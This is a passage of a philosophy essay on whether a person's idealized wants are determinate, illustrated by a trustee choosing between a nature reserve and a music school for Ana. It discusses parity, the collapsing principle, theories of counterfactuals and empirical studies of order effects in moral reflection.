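The evidence for this is thin. Tomasik calls many of his speculations just-so stories until further evidence comes in, and he bases his claim that people over about 25 almost never change their moral views on informal experience, with Peter Singer among the exceptions. He also notes that artificial brains could be reset to their starting conditions, which would undo the tracks in the snow. Nobody has run a long idealization of anyone, so we don't know how often different orders would lead to the same values.

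Michael Smith's defenders would still suspect a mistake in at least one of the two orders. When someone adds the same numbers in a different order and gets a different answer, we know there is a mistake because the sum doesn't depend on the order. But Ana can have made a mistake only if the right answer depends on something besides the results of her reflection. Many who appeal to idealization think that what is good for Ana is good *because* she would want it after reflection, and on that view there is nothing else to check her answers against. Someone who thinks her reflection tracks an independent value can call one order mistaken, but then that value settles what is good for her, and her idealized wants are only evidence about it.

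More information doesn't obviously help either. If the facts Ana has now don't settle how to weigh wild land against children's music lessons, it is hard to see how more facts of the same kind would. She could learn that one of her beliefs is false, such as the belief that the school has no room for more pupils, or learn what her choice would mean for a particular child. But both idealized Anas already have every such fact, and they still weigh the land and the lessons differently.

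### No single standpoint

Rosati doubts that even a better-informed advisor could compare everything at once and so avoid the effects of order. Norlin explains her argument by contrasting the choice between two lives with the choice between licorice and peach ice cream. Your tastes will be the same whichever ice cream you eat. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is also choosing whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

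Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that full-information accounts are unworkable. According to Murphy (1999), one of his reasons is that these accounts remove a person's limitations, which do much to shape her capacity to value things as she does. Murphy compares this to an objection that Michael Sandel and others make to John Rawls's theory of justice. In that theory, imaginary people choose principles for their society, and the critics object that these people are too detached from any particular context to decide anything.

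Norlin is not persuaded that Rosati has proved her point. He thinks she shows only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems.

Even a successful argument of this kind would not quite establish the indeterminacy reading. If no possible advisor could fully appreciate both lives, then nobody could be the fully informed Ana, and "what the fully informed Ana would want" has no sharpenings at all. We get several sharpenings only if we settle for more modest advisors, each of whom grasps some lives well and others poorly. Norlin suggests something like this, with full information meaning knowledge of everything the person is capable of knowing, and he thinks Rosati might accept it. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Both of Ana's idealized selves seem to meet those conditions, and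 they still disagree. Anyone who adds another advisor to judge between them has to say what that advisor cares about.

### Values to discover and values to create

These arguments rest on two pictures of reflection. On one, which suits the uncertainty reading, a person's idealized values are already fixed, and she uncovers them by reflecting. On the other, as she reflects she keeps facing decisions that her earlier values don't settle, such as which friends to trust or which of two conflicting intuitions to give up, and those decisions partly create her idealized values.

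In principle, one could test which picture fits a person by having her reflect many times from the same starting point, with small variations in books, company and mood. If she always ended with the same values, it would be natural to say that they were hers all along. If not, her values may be *under-defined*, meaning that even all the facts about her beliefs and psychology together don't single out one set of values as hers. Values can be under-defined to different degrees. Hers might be well defined on cruelty and her children's welfare but under-defined on how much she should sacrifice for strangers. Much of what she learns while reflecting will still be real discovery, such as finding out that an argument she relied on is invalid.

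Even if most runs of such a test ended at the same place, that wouldn't show that the endpoint was the person's true view. Tomasik finds that how often an endpoint appears depends on where the runs begin. If we idealized minds chosen arbitrarily from all possible minds, about as many might want to increase suffering as to reduce it, whereas he expects most evolved creatures to want to reduce it. Ana's case is less extreme, because every run would begin with Ana. But somebody would still have to decide which variations to include and how often to include each, and the frequencies would partly reflect those choices.

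Under-defined values are not necessarily a problem for the person who has them. She may know that several outlooks are open to her and be content with that, or she may be so strongly drawn to one that the existence of the others doesn't weaken its appeal.

Tomasik argues that she may respond in either way. Your moral views depend on your genes, culture and experiences, and you would hold different ones if you had grown up differently. He denies that you must therefore adjust your views towards those of other people or other versions of yourself, and says the choice is yours. You can treat your actual history as a source of bias to average away, or you can keep the values it gave you and seek agreement with others only for the sake of compromise. He adds that without any genes or experiences there would be no "you" whose views could be improved. Ana, on learning that another order of reflection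 would have made her favour the school, could therefore disregard this and give to the reserve. But she has not been asked, and her trustee would need some reason to disregard it on her behalf.

### Choosing a procedure

Perhaps the trustee finds a letter in which Ana writes that, before any important decision, she likes to get the facts straight by herself and only then talk to her friends. If what matters is what Ana wants, it seems perverse to say that her own way of making up her mind has no special standing.

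The letter deserves weight, but it reports one more thing Ana wanted, and we idealized her because her actual wants can be mistaken. If someone had told her that getting the facts first would make her lose interest in the school, she might have reconsidered getting the facts first. People sometimes reject a method when they see where it leads. Using her wish about method to correct her wishes about the money, but never the reverse, would treat her opinion about how to reflect as infallible. Some people also have no such opinion. A person who can't decide between land and music may be just as torn about how to decide.

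The trustee could instead ask which procedure Ana would favour if she were idealized, but to answer that he has to choose a procedure for idealizing her. Suppose he starts with both procedures and drops one as soon as none of the remaining idealized Anas would choose it.

- If both Anas would choose facts-first reflection, friends-first reflection drops out after one round, and it becomes determinate that Ana would want the reserve.
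- If each would choose the procedure that produced her, both procedures survive every round.
- If each regrets her own route and would choose the other's, both survive again. The facts-first Ana might think that she let the threat to the land crowd out everything else, and the friends-first Ana might think that her friends had pushed her.

So the question sometimes has an answer one level up. But people tend to approve of whatever led them to their current values, which makes the second outcome likely. For the same reason, an idealized Ana's endorsement of her own procedure counts for little; someone indoctrinated by a cult would probably endorse the indoctrination too.

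Tomasik thinks this continues without end, because views about how to idealize one's views need idealizing too. He adds that for any moral view, one possible procedure is to adopt that view, so the search has to start from a restricted list that somebody has drawn up. Yudkowsky suggests a similar search, in which the AI surveys the possible starting points and end points and asks what humane philosophers would think of them, in case one stands out as best. If several remain, he accepts any of them, "as long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live". That may be a reasonable attitude to the future of humanity, but it doesn't help the trustee choose between two organizations asking for the same money.

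Ana could have stopped the regress herself by deciding to make up her mind through facts-first reflection and to stand by the result. Her decision would be more like a promise than a discovery, just as promising to feed a neighbour's cat creates an obligation to her that wasn't settled before. If the letter records a decision of this kind, the trustee has good reason to follow it, even though Ana could equally well have decided the other way. If the letter only describes a habit, it may be evidence about her character, but both idealizations remain admissible. If there is no letter and the trustee chooses the procedure for her, his own decision favours the reserve or the school, and he should not describe it as what Ana would have wanted.

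## The view that the idealized ranking has gaps

On the gap reading, the trustee can deny that either of the two large gifts would be Ana's first choice. The claims "She would prefer Reserve to School", "She would prefer School to Reserve" and "She would value them equally" are all false.

A single idealization could leave Ana's ranking with a gap like this. She might understand everything about the land and the lessons and still determinately prefer neither. Or the trustee could keep both idealizations and count one option as better for Ana only if it is better on both. Split is then better than Nothing, and every other pair in the original table is unranked. Under this rule it is false that Reserve is better than School, whereas a supervaluationist, using the same two columns, says it is unsettled.

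No single utility function fits a ranking with gaps, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

### Incomparability and parity

Joseph Raz calls two options *incomparable* if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. He also proposed a test, which Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in *Value Incommensurability*, treat as an origin of the current debate. Two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and there is, or could be, a third option that is better than one but not the other. Two equally good options would fail this test, since anything better than one would be better than the other.

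Raz thinks some incomparability comes from a refusal to compare. On his view, part of being married is not seeing time with your spouse as something you could exchange for money. Ana has no such objection to weighing land against lessons, so a gap in her ranking would have to come from how different the two are.

Ruth Chang (2002) argues in *The possibility of parity* that options like these can be comparable. Besides better, worse and equally good, she recognizes a fourth relation, *on a par*. Two options on a par differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either. If two things differ in length, one must be longer, but Chang thinks value is different because things can be good in such different ways. Two careers might be similar in overall value, though neither is better and they aren't exactly equal.

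Her *chaining argument* for comparability can be adapted to Ana. Suppose a music school is so badly run that it would waste all her money. Reserve is clearly better than a gift to that school, so the two are comparable. Suppose the school then improves in small steps, each in one respect, until it is the school in the original case. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make two comparable options incomparable, so the original School must be comparable with Reserve too. If it is neither better nor worse than Reserve, nor equally good, the two must be on a par. Luke Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument depends on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Similar reasoning seems to show that a man can lose all his hair without going bald, because losing one hair never makes the difference. Chang replies that "comparable" could be vague only if "better",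 "worse", "equally good" or "on a par" were vague.

Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity in terms of attitudes. Typically, two options are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. This fits Ana's case, where each admissible idealization gives a preference she could reasonably have.

### Sweetening the school

Suppose the school also offers to hold a free concert in the town every summer, which both idealized Anas would value at 1. Call the improved gift School-plus.

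| Option | Idealization 1 | Idealization 2 | Expected value at 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| School | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| School-plus | 1 | 11 | 6 |

A trustee who averages at even odds now has to choose School-plus. A small improvement does normally break a tie. In Williams (2016), *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, someone who has chosen a charity only has to decide whether to pay by Visa or Mastercard. If Visa will add 0.5% to the donation, they should clearly use Visa. But many people judge that a concert would not settle the choice for someone torn between the land and the school.

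This judgement is the basis of the *small-improvement argument*, which has three premises:

1. Neither Reserve nor School is better than the other.
2. School-plus is better than School.
3. School-plus is not better than Reserve.

If Reserve and School were equally good, anything better than School would be better than Reserve, which contradicts the third premise. So they are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

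On the gap reading, all three premises can be true. School-plus is better than School on both idealizations but better than Reserve on only one. On the indeterminacy reading, the choice also stays open, but the argument fails because its first premise, that neither original gift is better, is determinately false. Each sharpening makes one of them better, so only the weaker claim that neither is *determinately* better is true. Someone torn between the gifts could easily confuse the two claims, so the feeling of being torn doesn't favour either reading.

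The judgement is also less secure for larger bonuses. School with a bonus is better than Reserve on both idealizations only if the bonus exceeds 10. With a bonus of 9, School scores 9 to Reserve's 10 on Idealization 1 and 19 to Reserve's 0 on Idealization 2, and both readings still leave the choice open. Many people who think a concert should make no difference might think the trustee should choose School with a bonus of 9.

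### Replies from the uncertainty reading

A defender of the uncertainty reading can say that the gifts were never exactly balanced, because the trustee's estimate of even odds was rough. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for Idealization 1, Reserve is worth 6 and School-plus only 5, so the reserve was better all along and the concert is too small to change that. When we can't tell which of two things is better, a slight improvement to one usually won't help us tell.

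In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), a chapter in the same collection, Chang doubts that for every pair of very different careers there is an exact truth about whether one more dollar of salary would make one of them better. But epistemicists already accept such exact cutoffs for "bald".

Another reply is that the trustee has no exact probability. His *credences are imprecise*, meaning that his evidence supports a range of probabilities and no single one within it. Williams mentions this as the better modern treatment of choices where nobody can quantify the odds, such as whether to invest in a start-up. If *p* is the probability of Idealization 1, then

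EV(Reserve) = 10*p* and EV(School-plus) = *p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 − 10*p*.

School-plus therefore has the higher expected value only if *p* is below 0.55. Suppose the letters and past gifts support only a range for *p*, from 0.4 to 0.6. School-plus leads 7 to 4 at 0.4 but trails 5 to 6 at 0.6, so the choice stays open, as people judge it should.

With a bonus of *b*, the break-even probability is (10 + *b*)/20, so any bonus above 2 would settle this trustee's choice. On the other two readings, only a bonus above 10 would. Imprecise credences explain why a concert makes no difference without implying that a bonus of 9 makes none. But the defender has conceded that something is unsettled. The trustee now needs a rule for choosing when different probabilities in his range favor different gifts, much as a supervaluationist needs one when different sharpenings favor different gifts.

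### Broome's collapsing principle

John Broome thinks that hard choices involve no gaps. In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), he argued that "better than" is vague and that hard comparisons are its borderline cases. *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022) distinguishes *soft* from *hard* incommensurateness. It is soft if it is borderline which option is better, and hard if it is determinate that neither is better and that they are not equally good. Incomparability and parity are both hard in this sense, and Broome thinks that betterness has only the soft kind.

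His original argument was that vagueness and determinate gaps can't both occur in one ordering. It depends on the *collapsing principle*, which is supposed to hold for every comparative, such as "redder than" or "better than". Applied to "better than", it has two conditions:

- It is false that Y is better than X.
- It is not false that X is better than Y. (It may be true, or it may be indeterminate.)

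According to the principle, X is better than Y if Y is definitely not better than X and X might be better than Y. The reasoning is that X then has a higher standing in the comparison, which should be enough to make it better.

Elson (2014), in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, explains Broome's argument by comparing a philosophy job with a range of banking jobs. The argument works equally well with gifts. Imagine a series of possible gifts to the school, each slightly better than the last, from one that the school would waste to one that would transform the life of every child in the county. The first is clearly worse than Reserve, and the last is clearly better. Suppose that the gifts in a middle stretch are determinately unranked against Reserve. It is hard to believe that this stretch has an exact upper end, where adding one violin turns an unranked gift into a better one.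 Near the top there should be borderline gifts, which are either better than Reserve or unranked against it, with nothing to settle which.

If a gift is one of these borderline cases, Reserve is definitely not better than the gift, and it is not false that the gift is better than Reserve. By the collapsing principle, the gift is better than Reserve, so it is not a borderline case. The same reasoning rules out borderline gifts at the lower end. So if there are gaps, their edges are perfectly sharp. Broome thinks it much more plausible that betterness is vague, and concludes that there are no gaps.

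The principle gives a strange result when it is borderline which idealizations are admissible. Suppose again that an option is better for Ana only if it is better on every admissible idealization. In a third idealization, she camps alone on the land for a month and comes to value Reserve at 12 and School at 0. It is borderline whether the month of camping distorts her values. Now suppose School gets a bonus of 11.

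| Option | Idealization 1 | Idealization 2 | Idealization 3 (borderline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| School with a bonus of 11 | 11 | 21 | 11 |

If the third idealization is inadmissible, the improved School is better than Reserve. If it is admissible, neither is better. Reserve is not better in either case, so the principle implies that the improved School is better. That is true only if camping is definitely a distortion, and it is odd that a concert series could show this. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, makes a more general case against Broome by showing how to add vagueness to a formal model of value that already allows incommensurability.

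### Counterexamples and Broome's later view

Defenders of the principle can reply that examples like the camping one assume the kind of indeterminacy that the principle rules out. Broome gave this reply to one of the counterexamples in Carlson's *Broome's Argument Against Value Incomparability* (2004), which calls the principle dubious. The counterexample compares two philosophers, Alf and Beth, who are equally able except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric. It is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher. So Beth is definitely not better than Alf, but it is indeterminate whether Alf is better than Beth.

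Elson found a counterexample that is harder to dismiss. One set of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A has ten tall men, set B has ten tall men and one who is borderline tall, and set C has eleven tall men. A is definitely not settaller than B, and it is not false that B is settaller than A. The principle therefore implies that B is settaller than A, so B's eleventh man must be tall. But the same reasoning makes C settaller than B, so he must not be tall. Elson concludes that if there are borderline cases, the principle leads to a contradiction, and if there are none, vagueness can't explain hard choices.

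Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, denies that the principle rules out borderline cases but still finds it implausible. Broome now accepts one of Elson's counterexamples. In it, Elson prefers large countries for his holidays but doesn't otherwise care about size, and France is borderline large. Broome thinks the preference is highly contrived and that the principle may still hold in ordinary cases. As he also points out, the example contains no gaps, because any country that is definitely neither better nor worse than France is exactly as good, so refuting the principle does not show that gaps exist.

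Carlson's *Vagueness, Incomparability, and the Collapsing Principle* (2013) and Herlitz and Andersson (2018) discuss a weaker principle, on which X must be either better than Y or equally good. Elson's cases don't refute it, and it would still rule out gaps. But Broome sees no reason to believe it once we give up the original. If camping can be a borderline distortion, the weaker principle is also false, since the improved School may be neither better than Reserve nor equally good.

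Broome now relies more on *gradation*. As we improve the gift to the school, it should come closer to being better than Reserve, even while the comparison is unsettled. Vagueness can explain this, because an improved gift is better than Reserve on every sharpening where the original was, and perhaps on others too. If the comparison is a gap, every gift in the unsettled range has the same status, definitely not better and definitely not worse than Reserve.

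Williams illustrates this with a numerical model. One donation would do 20 units of good for the arts, and another would do 25 units of good for homeless people. Good for the arts has weight *A*, and good for homeless people has weight 1 − *A*. The correct value of *A* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but nothing settles where in that range. The arts donation is better only if *A* is above about 0.556, which holds for 22% of the range. If the arts donation did 22 units of good instead of 20, it would be better if *A* were above about 0.532, which holds for 34% of the range. The comparison would still be unsettled, but the arts donation would be closer to being better.

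Ana's original two idealizations don't produce Broome's gradation, which would require many idealizations between them. Any bonus below 10 leaves School better than Reserve on one and worse on the other, so School-plus is no closer than School to being better than Reserve. Chang also doubts that we can always order options by small improvements, because a change that looks like an improvement may bring in a new consideration or make the option worse as a whole.

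Broome calls the evidence from gradation inconclusive, and his other main argument is about sequences of choices. Elson agrees with Broome's conclusion but defends it without the collapsing principle. Elson (2017) argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness already explains most of what is puzzling about hard choices. Since everyone accepts that "better" is vague, anyone who also believes in gaps needs to find something that only gaps can explain.

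### Angst

Chang thinks vagueness can't explain why we can't settle a hard choice by fiat. In one of her examples, Jack has to sort people into a bald pile and a pile for everyone else. When he arbitrarily puts Herbert, a borderline case, in one pile, there is nothing left to wonder about. But if a teacher can't decide which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful and arbitrarily declares one the winner, the question of how they compare is still open. Chang calls this leftover question a *resolutional remainder*.

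Williams replies that Herbert's case feels different only because nothing depends on it. In his own example, Alpha is about to enter a cabinet that will scramble her mind and body so badly that it will be indeterminate whether Omega, the person who steps out, is Alpha. She will receive a holiday and some luxuries, and she has to choose whether Omega or a third person, Beta, will do forced labour in exchange. Omega would have to work twice as hard for twice as long. If Alpha is Omega, she should choose Omega, because the person who suffers will also have had the benefits. If she isn't, she should choose Beta, because he would suffer less. Cutting Beta's labour from a day to 23 hours wouldn't settle the matter. Williams thinks it would be callous to flip a coin, and that Alpha will go on wondering whether she chose rightly, whichever way she chooses.

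He calls this feeling *angst* and distinguishes it from regret. If you can save only one of two cats from a burning house, you may feel terrible about the other, but you can still tell yourself you did your best, which Alpha can't do.

His explanation starts from his view that someone who must act on an indeterminate question makes a groundless judgement and then sticks to it. If Alpha chooses Omega, she commits herself to believing that she is Omega, and so that she chose rightly. But someone else in her position could have made the opposite judgement on the same evidence, and each would have to think that the other was wrong. Alpha therefore has to admit that the method they both used is unreliable, since it produces false answers as well as true ones. People who think that they formed a belief unreliably are continually tempted to reopen the question, which is distressing when the stakes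 are high but hardly matters when they are low.

Chang answers that hard choices don't require high stakes or disagreeing peers. Little depends on the finger paintings, and the teacher may feel perfectly confident, but how the paintings compare is still an open question. She also says that if fiat can't settle hard choices about value, it is unclear how vagueness helps explain them.

It is less clear that stipulation settles Herbert's case. It leaves no further question for Jack only because he wanted nothing except to finish sorting. The trustee wants to do right by Ana, so stipulating a meaning for "what Ana would want" doesn't answer his question, even if the phrase was only vague.

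If Reserve and School are determinately on a par, either choice is permissible, and a trustee who sees this knows how they compare. Chang holds that committing oneself to one of them remains hard, and that doing so gives one a new reason to choose it. This difficulty concerns what to care for, which is different from doubting whether one chose rightly. A trustee who accepts parity and still has that doubt is either mistaken or has not fully accepted parity. He would have good reason for the doubt on the indeterminacy reading, or if one of the two extrapolations were correct and he didn't know which.

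## Whether there is a fact about what the person would have wanted

A trustee who has funded the school and still doubts his choice is wondering what Ana would have wanted after an idealization, though she never went through either one. "She would have wanted the reserve" is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have followed if something false had been true. On the uncertainty reading, this claim is either true or false. On the indeterminacy reading, nothing settles whether it is true or false. On one version of the gap reading, both this claim and the same claim about the school are false. Each answer has a theory of counterfactuals that supports it.

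### Closest worlds

Philosophers usually explain counterfactuals with *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could have gone. To decide whether a match would have lit if someone had struck it, we consider worlds where someone strikes it and everything else stays as much like the actual world as possible, and check whether it lights there. Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) developed theories of this kind, but they disagree about cases where several such worlds are equally similar to the actual one.

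Stalnaker assumes that a single world is always closest. In that world Ana either chooses Reserve or doesn't, so either she would have chosen it or she would not have. This is an instance of *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that for any A and B, either B would have been true if A had been, or B would have been false if A had been.

Ties between equally close worlds are a problem for this assumption. Quine asks whether the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, would both have been French or both Italian if they had been compatriots. Neither the French world nor the Italian one seems closer to ours. Similarly, a world where Ana learns the facts first may be no closer to ours than one where she starts with her friends. Stalnaker replies with the supervaluationist method, treating each way of breaking the tie as a sharpening. It is then indeterminate whether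 Ana would have chosen Reserve, but determinately true that she either would or would not have.

Lewis drops the assumption. Roughly, he counts "she would have chosen Reserve" as true only if she chooses it in all the closest worlds. If she chooses Reserve in some of them and School in others, it is false that she would have chosen Reserve and false that she would have chosen School. On his definition of "might", she might have chosen Reserve if it is false that she would not have, so here she might have chosen either.

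Ordinary English usage seems to support Stalnaker's theory. If someone asks whether Ana would have chosen the reserve and we say no, we normally mean that she would have chosen something else. On Lewis's theory, the answer can be no even if it isn't true that she would have chosen something else. But Lewis has a good explanation of why "She would have chosen the reserve, though she might not have" sounds contradictory, because it is a contradiction on his definition of "might". Stalnaker takes this "might" to express what the speaker can't rule out. On his view, the sentence is odd for the same reason as "It's raining, though it might not be", because the speaker half withdraws what she has just asserted.

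Stalnaker's theory with ties fits the indeterminacy reading, but it doesn't exclude the uncertainty reading. An epistemicist can say that "closest" has exact boundaries we can't discover, and that it picks out one world. Lewis's theory leaves a gap if "better for Ana" means "what she would prefer if idealized", because neither Reserve nor School is then better, and they are not equally good. This gap is peculiar because each idealized Ana has a complete ranking and would give the trustee a firm answer if he could ask her. If there were only one closest idealization, and it left Ana with determinately no preference between the gifts, Stalnaker and Lewis would agree that her ranking has a gap.

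Similarity to the actual world also has nothing to do with whose standpoint should count. Suppose the library closes for August and Ana's friends have dinner together every Friday. The closest world may then be one where she starts with her friends, and both theories could imply that she would have wanted the school. But the library's closing is no reason to think that the school would be good for her.

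The trustee can avoid the problem by saying which procedure he has in mind. "If she had learned the facts first, she would have wanted the reserve" is true on either theory, and so is the matching claim about starting with her friends. He still needs to know which procedure should guide him, and he can't learn that from a theory of counterfactuals. The choice of theory matters more when a single procedure could lead her to different conclusions.

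### When the idealization depends on chance

Suppose everyone agrees on a single procedure for idealizing Ana, in which the random decay of a radioactive atom determines who joins her first for a long conversation. There is a 30% chance that it will be a music teacher, and Ana will end up favouring the school, and a 70% chance that it will be a warden from the reserve, and she will end up favouring the reserve. Nobody ever carries out the procedure. Would she have wanted the school?

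One answer is that there is a brute fact about what the person would have wanted, which nothing else explains. *No fact of the middle* (Khoo 2022) calls such a fact a *middle fact*. It is a truth about what would have happened in a situation that never arose, and no other kind of fact entails it. Followers of the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina believe that God knows facts like these about what free creatures would do.

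| Claim | Stalnaker | Lewis | Brute facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a 30% chance that she would want the school | True | True | True |
| She would have wanted the school | Indeterminate | False | True or false, but unknowable |
| Either she would have wanted the school or she would have wanted the reserve | Determinately true | False | True |
| She would have wanted one or the other | Determinately true | True | True |

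Everyone accepts the first claim, and the trustee can know it if he knows how the procedure works. So the 30% chance reflects neither ignorance nor indeterminacy. The theories disagree only about the second and third claims. The trustee is ignorant of something only if there are brute facts. On Lewis's theory he knows everything there is to know, including that "she would have wanted the school" is false.

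That is hard to accept if the chance is high. Even if it were 99%, "she would have wanted the school" would be false on Lewis's theory as long as some of the closest worlds were ones where she did not want it. Physics may give bizarre outcomes a tiny chance almost everywhere, and Alan Hájek concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false. Lewis can reply that a remarkable fluke makes a world less like ours, so worlds with such flukes are not among the closest. This reply may allow "Ana would not have wanted the money burned" to be true, but meeting the warden would not be a remarkable fluke if it had a 1% chance.

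Stalnaker's theory fits better with how we talk about likelihood. If we weight the sharpenings by the chances, "she would have wanted the school" is true to degree 0.3. Unlike the degree we got earlier by counting idealizations, this one doesn't depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If two music teachers might have come, each with a 15% chance, the total would still be 30%.

Khoo argues that there are no middle facts. If there were, we wouldn't know them, so we wouldn't know whether regret is fitting in cases where we clearly do know that it is. Suppose you fail to throw a rope to a drowning man, and the rope would have had a 90% chance of saving him. You clearly have something to regret. But if regret depends on a hidden fact about whether he would have caught the rope, you can't be sure that you do. A defender of middle facts could reply that regret depends only on the chance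 you denied him. Then middle facts would no longer matter to regret, and it would be harder to see what role they play.

The other two sources of the 30% in Yudkowsky's banana case, unknown variables and intractable calculations, usually amount to ignorance, but only if the starting point is exact. Even in a deterministic world, "if you had rolled the die" doesn't specify how hard you would have rolled it, and different throws give different numbers. "If Ana had thought it over for a year" also doesn't specify what she would have eaten for breakfast on the first day. Starting from a complete readout of her brain would help, but someone would still have to specify everything that happens to her afterwards.

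A chance event tomorrow also differs from one in an idealization that nobody runs, because anyone who waits will see whether you want the banana. Even a perfect simulation of Ana would give her trustee only one random draw from the possible outcomes. With these chances, two independent runs would disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so a run that ended with the school wouldn't show that she would have wanted the school.

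### An advisor who knows everything

Even someone who knew everything might not be able to tell the trustee what to do. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, begins from the difference between objective and subjective senses of "ought". If a respectable doctor gives you pills that, unknown to you, are poisonous, you subjectively ought to take them but objectively ought to throw them away. Hare then argues that there are two objective oughts, one concerning what an omniscient, rational creature with appropriate interests would want you to do and the other concerning what there is most reason to do, and that in some situations they require different things.

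A case about Ana's money shows how this could happen. Suppose that her values are settled, and that the trustee has to choose between two ways of replanting burned woodland on the reserve, one with a 40% chance of working and the other with a 90% chance. He picks the first, and it happens to work. If there is no fact about whether the other method would have worked, an omniscient creature knows only that the first method worked and that the other had a 90% chance, so it is glad that he chose as he did. Yet he surely had more reason to choose the other method. If he had chosen that one and it had worked, the creature would have been glad of that instead, so its wishes can't guide his choice in advance.

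If there were brute facts, the creature would know how both methods would have turned out, and its wishes would not have to depend on the trustee's luck. If there are no brute facts, Hare's distinction is a reason to be careful with full-information accounts of a person's good. Even if there is a fact about what the fully informed Ana would want her trustee to do, he might have most reason to do something else.

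### Order effects in philosophers

Whether chance or order changes the views people end up with is partly an empirical question. The best-known evidence comes from *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012), which varied the order in which professional philosophers and two comparison groups were given moral scenarios. Order affected the judgments of all three groups to a similar degree, and it also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

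The obvious reply is that the philosophers had not thought hard enough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two cases where a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack where it will kill one person. The other case was either Push, where someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, or Drop, where someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

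They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants spent about twice as long on the cases, with a median of 98 seconds on the first and 66 on the second.

| Result | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Average badness rating of Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Participants who rated Push and Switch as equally bad | 24% | 45% |
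| Participants who rated Drop and Switch as equally bad | 46% | 70% |

Neither reflection nor expertise nor having a stable opinion beforehand reduced the effect of order. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave the two cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. The shift was larger than among the other philosophers, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the findings.

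Each participant saw the cases in only one order, but because the order was random, some must have judged differently than they would have in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count this as bias, since they assume philosophers would not accept order as a reason. That supports the suspicion that at least one of Ana's idealizations contains a mistake. But it doesn't show which answer is mistaken, because neither 3.2 nor 4.2 is the rating people would give with no order at all.

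The evidence on principles is weaker, and principles matter more to Ana's case because they could guide years of later reflection. In 2012, philosophers' acceptance of the Doctrine of Double Effect, on which it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, was 62% after one order of cases and 46% after the other. In 2015, it was 59% and 62%, which is no detectable effect, but only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison. A couple of minutes of thought is also very little idealization, so the experiments show that brief reflection doesn't remove order effects but not whether a year of reflection would.

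### Simulated reflection

Computer models can run a very simple form of reflection to completion. They use *reflective equilibrium*, a method named by John Rawls in which someone adjusts her particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a model by Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun to test whether this process gives a unique result.

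An agent in the model has a set of *commitments*, *C*, which are the sentences she accepts or rejects, and a *theory*, *T*. A fixed list of valid arguments determines what follows from what. Starting from her initial commitments, *C*₀, she alternately revises her theory and her commitments to raise the score

*Z* = 0.55 × *A* + 0.35 × *S* + 0.10 × *F*,

where *A* measures how well the theory accounts for her commitments, *S* how systematic the theory is, and *F* how faithful her commitments are to those she started with.

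In one example, she starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a trolley so that one workman dies instead of five, and a bystander must not shove a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. The principle "You must let five die if saving them requires killing one" fits the first and third but contradicts the second. With the weights above, she adopts the principle and gives up her judgment that diverting the trolley is permissible. With different weights, she might have kept that judgment and looked for another principle.

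Freivogel generated 13,000 sets of arguments about seven abstract sentences and gave each set two random starting points. He counted only the best outcomes, where no other state has a higher score and the theory accounts for exactly the agent's commitments.

- Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such outcome, and 10,440 of these (77%) led to exactly one.
- In 2,444 pairs, both starting points led to exactly one outcome. It was the same outcome in 648 pairs (27%).
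- Commitments that could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% of pairs at the start to 31% at the end.

So even with the same starting point, arguments and weights, nearly a quarter of the successful agents could reach more than one outcome. This happens only when several revisions score equally well and the program picks one at random. The theories of counterfactuals therefore disagree about such an agent in the same way as they do about an idealized Ana whose reflection depends on a radioactive atom. Freivogel's other choices of weights gave similar results, with between 77% and 83% of starting points leading to a unique outcome.

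The model leaves out most of what makes Ana's two idealizations differ. The agent has all the arguments from the start and considers whole theories at once, so it never learns one fact before another. Freivogel expects less agreement in realistic cases, because a real inquiry might involve over a hundred sentences and many more ties. With 2,186 starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments, the agents typically reached only about 22 different sets of commitments, but each sentence was accepted in at least one of those 22 and rejected in at least one. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several views, but not just any view.

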